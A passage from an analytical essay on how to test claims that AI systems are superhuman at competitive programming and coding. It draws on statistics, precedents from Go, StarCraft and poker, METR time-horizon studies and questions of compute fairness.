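| 100 | 64% | 56 | 77 |
| 200 | 76% | 14 | 21 |
| 400 | 91% | 4 | 7 |

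These numbers are approximate, and the smallest should be one or two higher. They also assume a spread at the low end of what Quan and colleagues found for most models. With a spread of 500 points, a 100-point lead takes about 155 contests to show. With a spread of 578 points, which Nvidia's small model had on its harder contests, it takes about 207.

The performance-rating column treats the human's rating as exactly known, but an established Codeforces rating has a standard error of about 84 points. Testing the AI system more doesn't reduce that error. Even after thousands of contests, the system's measured lead would have to exceed about 138 points to be convincing. The developer can avoid this problem by rating the person and the system on the same contests, but only if the person enters enough of them.

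That is difficult because strong rounds are scarce. Only three of the 37 contests from 2025 that Zheng, Dong and colleagues kept were Division 1. OpenAI's test set for o3 suggests there are about 20 strong rounds a year, and DeepSeek's test set for V4-Pro suggests about 24. At those rates, someone who never missed a round would take between two and three years to enter 56, and more than three years to enter 77. Top competitors also miss rounds, and four of the ten highest-rated people apparently entered none in the month to 26 May 2026.

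Proving a 100-point lead over a particular person is hardly worth attempting, because the AI model would be obsolete long before the test ended. The highest rating reported for a model rose by more than 700 points in the 14 months between the announcements of o3 and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The number of contests needed is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so proving a 400-point lead takes only a sixteenth as many, and a few months of contests could be enough.

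### How researchers tested the claim in Go, StarCraft and poker

Developers of game-playing programs faced the same problem earlier. Their evidence ranged from five games to 10,000 hands of cards.

In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European Go champion. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that AlphaGo won all five formal games and three of the five faster informal ones. Fan chose the time limits, an impartial referee oversaw the match, and both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide it.

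The 5–0 result is just enough to show that AlphaGo had a better than even chance of winning a game against Fan, who wasn't the world's best player. Counting all ten games, for a score of 8–2, would have put the lower bound on that chance at 0.49, just below even. Without the advance agreement on which games would count, readers couldn't have known whether DeepMind had picked the better half.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one, according to RealKM's *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. The result is weak statistical evidence that AlphaGo was the stronger player, because an evenly matched player would win at least four games out of five 19% of the time. The lower bound on AlphaGo's chance of winning a game is 0.34.

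The decisive result came in January 2017, when a later version, AlphaGo Master, beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports the score, which is one more than the 59 straight wins needed to show 95% reliability.

Once people could no longer win, DeepMind measured progress by playing its programs against each other. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11. In a separate tournament, its rating was 327 points above Master's, which predicts an 87% win rate, so the rating formula still worked well between two programs far above any human.

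In StarCraft II, a strategy game, each player controls one of three "races" with different abilities. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues entered DeepMind's AlphaStar anonymously on the game's official matchmaking service (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). The final version played 30 games with each race, and its ratings of 6275, 6048 and 5835 placed it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players.

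OpenAI reported the same percentile for o3, and it has the same weakness, since 0.2% of 90,000 is still 180 people. The AlphaStar team also checked its rating method on a professional player, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, and got a rating of 6334. By the paper's win formula, AlphaStar would have beaten a player with that rating about 46% of the time with its best race and 19% with its worst.

Vinyals and colleagues claimed that AlphaStar had reached "Grandmaster level", the game's top league, but didn't call it superhuman. Wünsch, who worked on the project, wrote that AlphaStar's control "doesn't feel superhuman". Dave Churchill, an AI researcher quoted by Garisto (2019), said AlphaStar was "not yet even close" to world-champion level.

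An earlier version had won ten games out of ten against two professionals in December 2018, which would give a bound of 0.74. But that version could see more of the map at once and act more freely than the later one, and it played only one race on one map. One of the professionals, Wünsch, wasn't playing his usual race. The ten wins also showed little about how the system would do under different rules. When DeepMind tried a prototype with a more human-like view of the map, it lost a game to the other professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz.

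In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm tested a program called Pluribus in six-player games. Luck decides most single hands, so they needed many. Over 12 days, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million. The professionals shared $50,000 according to their results, which gave them a reason to play well. Each kept the same alias throughout, so opponents could study one another's habits without knowing their identities.

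Brown and Sandholm measured winnings in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand and used a technique called AIVAT to remove much of the luck from Pluribus's results. Pluribus won 48 units per hand, with a standard error of 25. The one-sided p-value was 0.028, so a program with no real advantage would do this well about 3% of the time. The lower bound on Pluribus's winnings was about 7 units per hand, only just above zero.

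In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Pluribus won 32 units per hand overall (p = 0.014). Its win over Darren Elias was statistically significant on its own, but its win over Chris Ferguson was not (p = 0.107).

"Superhuman" in that paper's title therefore means better on average than a group of elite professionals. Brown and Sandholm didn't show that Pluribus beats the best player almost every time, which would be an unreasonable standard for poker. Their evidence that it is better on average is sound, but even after 10,000 hands, its measured advantage was less than two standard errors from zero.

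Programming contests are less affected by luck, since everyone gets the same problems, but they take much more work to repeat. A computer can deal another hand with almost no effort, while experts have to write each new programming problem, and nobody can reuse it as a fair test once the solution is public. A match of 59 contests with five problems each would need 295 new problems.

A short series can also miss weaknesses that people would find with practice. According to the poker paper, AI systems had beaten top players at StarCraft II and Dota 2, but people learned to beat them with practice. Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady over 12 days, so the professionals probably hadn't found a weakness. Programmers can't probe a rival's habits in this way, but problem setters can choose tasks that favour people, as AtCoder's organisers tried to do for the 2026 heuristic final.

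### A sound test

An organiser could test whether a system is better on average than the best human by running eight live contests, with the contests, the version of the system and the pass mark named in advance. If the pass mark were seven wins, an evenly matched system would have only a 3.5% chance of passing. A system with a 400-point lead would pass 84% of the time, but one with a 200-point lead would pass only 39% of the time, so failing wouldn't show that the system had no lead.

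If the contests aren't known yet, researchers can use a rule to choose them. Li and colleagues took the first 12 Codeforces rounds after their chosen cutoff date that had official solutions. Their test had other weaknesses, but this rule left no room for picking favourable contests.

The organiser would also name the human opponents, including most of the current top ten, and pay them to turn up and try hard. If too few came, the contest wouldn't count, whatever the result. Without that condition, a system could win in weeks when the strongest people were busy.

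Giving humans and a system the same amount of time is not enough to make the rules equal. Vinyals and colleagues limited AlphaStar to 22 different actions in any five seconds and consulted professional players about what was fair, but acknowledged that no accepted standard existed. In programming contests, computing power is the hardest thing to equalise. In the 2016 AlphaGo paper, the version running on 176 graphics processors was rated 250 points above the one running on eight. A developer should therefore state a computing budget before the contest, and could enter a second copy of the system with a much smaller budget to show how much of the lead came from hardware.

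Someone other than the developer should run the test. The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, is a useful example. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that AI companies received the problems only after the pupils had sat the exam, had to submit their answers by a deadline, and sent them to the organisers for grading. Xiaohongshu, one of the companies, said that the rules strictly forbade human help during the test. A programming contest can also start the AI systems and the human contestants at the same moment.

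Only one run per contest should count towards the pass mark, and the organiser should know which one before it starts. Afterwards, the developer can run the same system on the same problems several more times, as Ginsburg and colleagues did with a related system after the IOI. If the live run won but most of the repeats would have lost, the win was lucky. The repeats don't count as extra contests, because they use the same problems and human scores.

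Proving that a system beats the best human 95% of the time is much harder. AtCoder holds one algorithm final a year, so 59 straight wins starting in 2026 would take until 2084. A practical test would have to combine live wins with margins of victory, simulated contests held after the system's training ended, and matches against older AI systems that have already competed with people. The combined result would depend more on the rating formula than a plain count of wins does, so the developer should report it separately.

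Finally, the developer should publish every entry, including losses, abandoned runs and contests that didn't count, with the time and result of each submission. Vinyals and colleagues released the replays of all of AlphaStar's online games, so anyone can check its record. If the developer also registered each entry publicly before the contest started, it couldn't quietly leave out a loss.

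## Does winning contests show superhuman coding ability in general?

A system that passed the eight-contest test would show that it beats the best people at contests. Reports of such wins often describe the system as a better programmer than any human. That broader claim needs separate evidence, because contests cover a small and unusual part of programming.

### What contests leave out

Contest problems are fully specified, a judge checks whether each solution works, and nobody has to maintain the program afterwards. Problem setters remove almost every other difficulty so that only the algorithm is hard.

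Most paid programming is different from contest programming. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. A programmer has to find the cause in several hundred thousand lines that other people wrote, ask someone what should happen to the customers already charged, and make a change that doesn't break refunds. None of this takes a clever algorithm. No automatic judge can confirm that the repair is correct, and a clumsy repair may cause problems two years later, when somebody else has to change the same code.

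Contest skill is the ability to solve short, complete algorithm problems within a time limit. Coding ability includes that skill and everything the shop's programmer has to do.

Contest problems specify the right answer for every input, and AI systems also exploit this in a way that people mostly can't. GrandCode, built by Li, Sun and colleagues, searches for inputs on which two of its candidate programs disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong. It also checks candidates against a slow but reliable program. Both methods depend on the complete specification. A shop has no reliable program for deciding who deserves a refund, so its refund code can't be checked this way.

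Training also favours tasks that are easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and a reward strengthens whatever worked, so developers need an easy way to recognise success. The research institute Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the same speed-up may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

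A task can be large and still easy to check. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a model must rebuild an entire existing program without seeing its source code. That is far more work than a contest problem, but the original program still determines exactly what the new one must do.

### The argument that contest skill carries over

The classic evidence comes from *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which reports the results of OpenAI's models of 2024 and early 2025 on Codeforces and two software tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must edit the code of existing software projects to resolve 500 real bugs and requests. HackerRank Astra has 65 projects that span several files and use common web frameworks. The table gives the gain at each step, with the software gains in percentage points.

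| Step | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified | Astra, solved at first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | +450 | +8.1 | +10.0 |
| o1-preview to o1 | +415 | +8.6 | +3.0 |
| o1 to o3 | +1,051 | +22.8 | – |

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by about two percentage points per 100 rating points at every step, which is surprisingly steady for two such different tests. The relationship was not steady on Astra, where two almost equal increases in rating came with gains of ten points and then three.

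OpenAI concludes that better reasoning helps with real software work as well as with contests, which is plausible. But each model in the table was also better overall than the one before, with more training of a general kind, so the rating and the software scores may have risen together only because the whole model improved. If so, a rating is a good sign of coding ability while developers raise it by improving the whole model, but a poor one once they start training for contests.

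OpenAI could have tested this with o1-ioi, a version of o1 that it trained further for contests. That training alone raised the contest rating by 134 points, so at two percentage points per 100 rating points, it should have raised the SWE-bench Verified score by nearly three percentage points. The paper reports software results for GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1 and o3, but not for o1-ioi.

### The argument that it doesn't

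Nvidia's 2026 models show how much training aimed at contests can raise a score. Ginsburg and colleagues collected 22,000 contest problems, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 1.2 million worked solutions, and trained a small general-purpose model on them. The small model's success rate on *LiveCodeBench Pro* with one attempt per problem rose from 17.6% to 71.6%, slightly ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the 2025 IOI problems, it also overtook Nvidia's Ultra model, which uses about 18 times as many parameters at each step.

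All three of the team's benchmarks consist of contest problems, and Ginsburg and colleagues say their findings may not generalise beyond competitive programming. The results therefore don't show that the small model became four times better at programming in general, or better at it than Ultra.

The same paper also contains evidence for the other side. The large Ultra model gained much less from contest training. On *LiveCodeBench Pro* it went from 72.6% to 74.5%, so it had nearly all of that skill before the specialised training began. Even the version that Nvidia prepared for the live 2026 IOI, with worked solutions from a better teacher, went only from 45.5% to 59.4% of the available points on the 2025 problems. (Nvidia later compressed it to run faster, which cost some accuracy.)

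A contest win is better evidence of general coding ability when it comes from a general model than from a system specialized for contests. GrandCode is more specialized, since it was trained on contest problems at every stage and has a classifier that sorts problems into five levels of difficulty. OpenAI's 2026 AtCoder winner is closer to a general model, if it really was comparable to GPT-5.6.

A strong correlation between contest ratings and software scores across many models wouldn't show that one skill helps the other. Newer models tend to be better at both, so such a correlation is almost guaranteed. A correlation among people wouldn't carry over to models either, because a person with a high rating has probably written a lot of other code, while a model that has studied a million contest solutions may not have learned anything else.

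A more informative experiment compares the same model before and after contest training, on software tasks that the training didn't include. Nvidia plans to release its contest version of Ultra, so outsiders could run this experiment.

### How models compare with skilled professionals

The most relevant evidence on coding beyond contests comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models METR tested usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

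METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. A 27-hour task is more than ten times as long as a whole Codeforces round.

METR's tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are closer to ordinary work than contest problems are. But *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained, well specified and scorable by a computer, which is also true of contest problems.

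According to the same page, the people METR hires and times on its tasks are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Those who attempt software tasks have more experience than the rest. All of them generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The description is older than the November tasks, so it may not fit the people who attempted those.

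These testers are probably better than the average working programmer, but METR didn't select them as the best in the world. On Codeforces, the gap between above-average programmers and the best is enormous, as o3's distance from the top-rated human showed. Software engineering has no ranking from which to pick the top ten engineers, so it's unclear whom a system would have to beat to be better than the best human engineer.

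The testers also haven't worked with the code before. METR says its two-hour tasks are what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and that someone who already knows the project would be faster. A programmer who has maintained the online shop for six years might find the double charge in minutes.

Choosing different testers would change the results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that an error in human times as large as the typical difference between two testers would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If that also holds for the November tasks, the 27-hour horizon would be about 12 hours with testers 2.3 times as fast. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis.

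Other features of the method make the models look worse. METR averages the times of successful human attempts only, and ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, adds that people fail more often as tasks get longer, while METR holds the models to the same success rate at every length, so a model that completes 50% of very long tasks may be outperforming people. METR gives little weight to the human failure rates because the testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

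The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people from two to thirty minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

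### What happens when nobody can check the answer automatically

The models METR tested did worse on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, describes one such task, in which models designed new tests for AI systems. METR staff found none of the designs useful. However, METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

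Designing tests isn't quite programming, so a model could be weak at it and still be superhuman at coding. OpenAI's internal figures are harder to dismiss. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI published a second report under the same title. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

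That last failure rate is for programming at a company that has some of the best models in the world and every reason to use them well. The jobs were hard ones in a large existing system, so even a very good engineer might fail some of them. But a company with a superhuman programmer would expect it to do much better than one in four.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), by the commentator Ramez Naam, converts the companies' figures into 80% time horizons, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. By Naam's calculation, the horizon at OpenAI is 33 times shorter than the benchmark-based estimate for the same models, and at Google it is 41 times shorter. Another of Naam's comparisons implies that OpenAI's 80% horizon is only about 12 minutes.

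That seems to clash with a 46% success rate on jobs of two to four hours, but the two figures are consistent if success on real work falls slowly as tasks get longer. Some five-minute requests fail because they are unclear or impossible, and these failures alone can keep the success rate under 80% for all but the shortest jobs. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the analysis. The factor of 33 is therefore a shaky estimate of how much weaker models are at real work, though METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

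Epoch AI tested six of the newest models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which score highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Epoch is a research organisation, so these tasks probably involved a good deal besides code.

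### Equal time, equal cost or no limits?

A system can make more attempts than a person in the same amount of time, and Nvidia's results show how much this can raise its score. The general version of Ultra averaged 304 points out of 600 on the 2025 IOI problems with one program per problem. With five rounds of up to 200 programs each, it averaged 502, well above the gold medal threshold of 438.3.

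For the live 2026 run, the team compressed the model so that each processor produced 3.7 times as much text. This lowered the score from a single attempt by about 40 points out of 600, but the team accepted the loss because making more attempts helped more in a timed contest.

One could object that it's unfair to compare an AI's hundreds of parallel attempts with one person's work. One way to test this objection is to pool the people's answers too. Pooling wouldn't have helped at AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final, because no human solved either of the problems that the best finalist missed. The IOI result looks less secure by this standard, because the scores for the best pupil answer to each problem might well have added up to more than Nvidia's 535.4 points.

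Comparing at equal cost can change the result. Nvidia used at most 7,600 processor-hours, which would cost up to $38,000 if a processor rents for $5 an hour (an assumed round figure). That would pay a specialist at $200 an hour for 190 hours. A strong contestant with almost five working weeks to spend on six problems would surely score above 535.4. But Sakana AI spent only $1,300 on its win in an open AtCoder contest, which would pay the same specialist for six and a half hours. At that price, the system may well be ahead on both time and cost.

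Costs matter in ordinary programming too. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in charges for coding agents, enough to pay 14 engineers at $200 an hour for an eight-hour day. The work could be excellent value if it finishes an important project sooner, but it shouldn't be compared with one person's output.

A comparison without limits shows what a system can do at all, which is what someone worried about dangerous capabilities needs to know. It should also remove the limits on humans, since people given more time can solve problems that no one solved during the contest. A system that does in hours what experts can do in a week has superhuman speed, but that doesn't show whether it can solve problems that experts would never solve.

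When comparing AI systems with people in contests, equal time is the sensible default because the rules already impose it, as long as the developer publishes the computing cost. For claims about programmers in general, a comparison at equal cost seems more useful, since most people who hear such claims want to know whether a system could replace someone they pay.

### Which wording fits which evidence

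The table runs from the narrowest claim to the broadest. "Superhuman" here means above the best human on average.

| Wording | Evidence it needs | Evidence at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Above nearly all humans at timed algorithm contests" | Simulated contests after the training cutoff, with a rating well above 3000 | Good |
| "Superhuman at timed algorithm contests" | Repeated live contests against named top competitors | One lopsided AtCoder final, with no published limit on computing power |
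| "As good as skilled professionals at self-contained coding tasks" | The same tasks, given to hired professionals | Good, from METR |
| "Superhuman at self-contained coding tasks" | The same tasks, given to the best specialists, with strong incentives | METR's testers weren't the world's best |
| "Superhuman programmer" | Long projects in large existing code, judged by the people who rely on it, against engineers who know it well | Agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks at OpenAI |

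Shortening a claim can move it to a lower row of this table. Li, Sun and colleagues limit their claim about the strongest human programmers to "the most competitive coding tasks", so it belongs in the second row at best. A headline that ends at "programmers" drops that limit and moves the claim to the last row.
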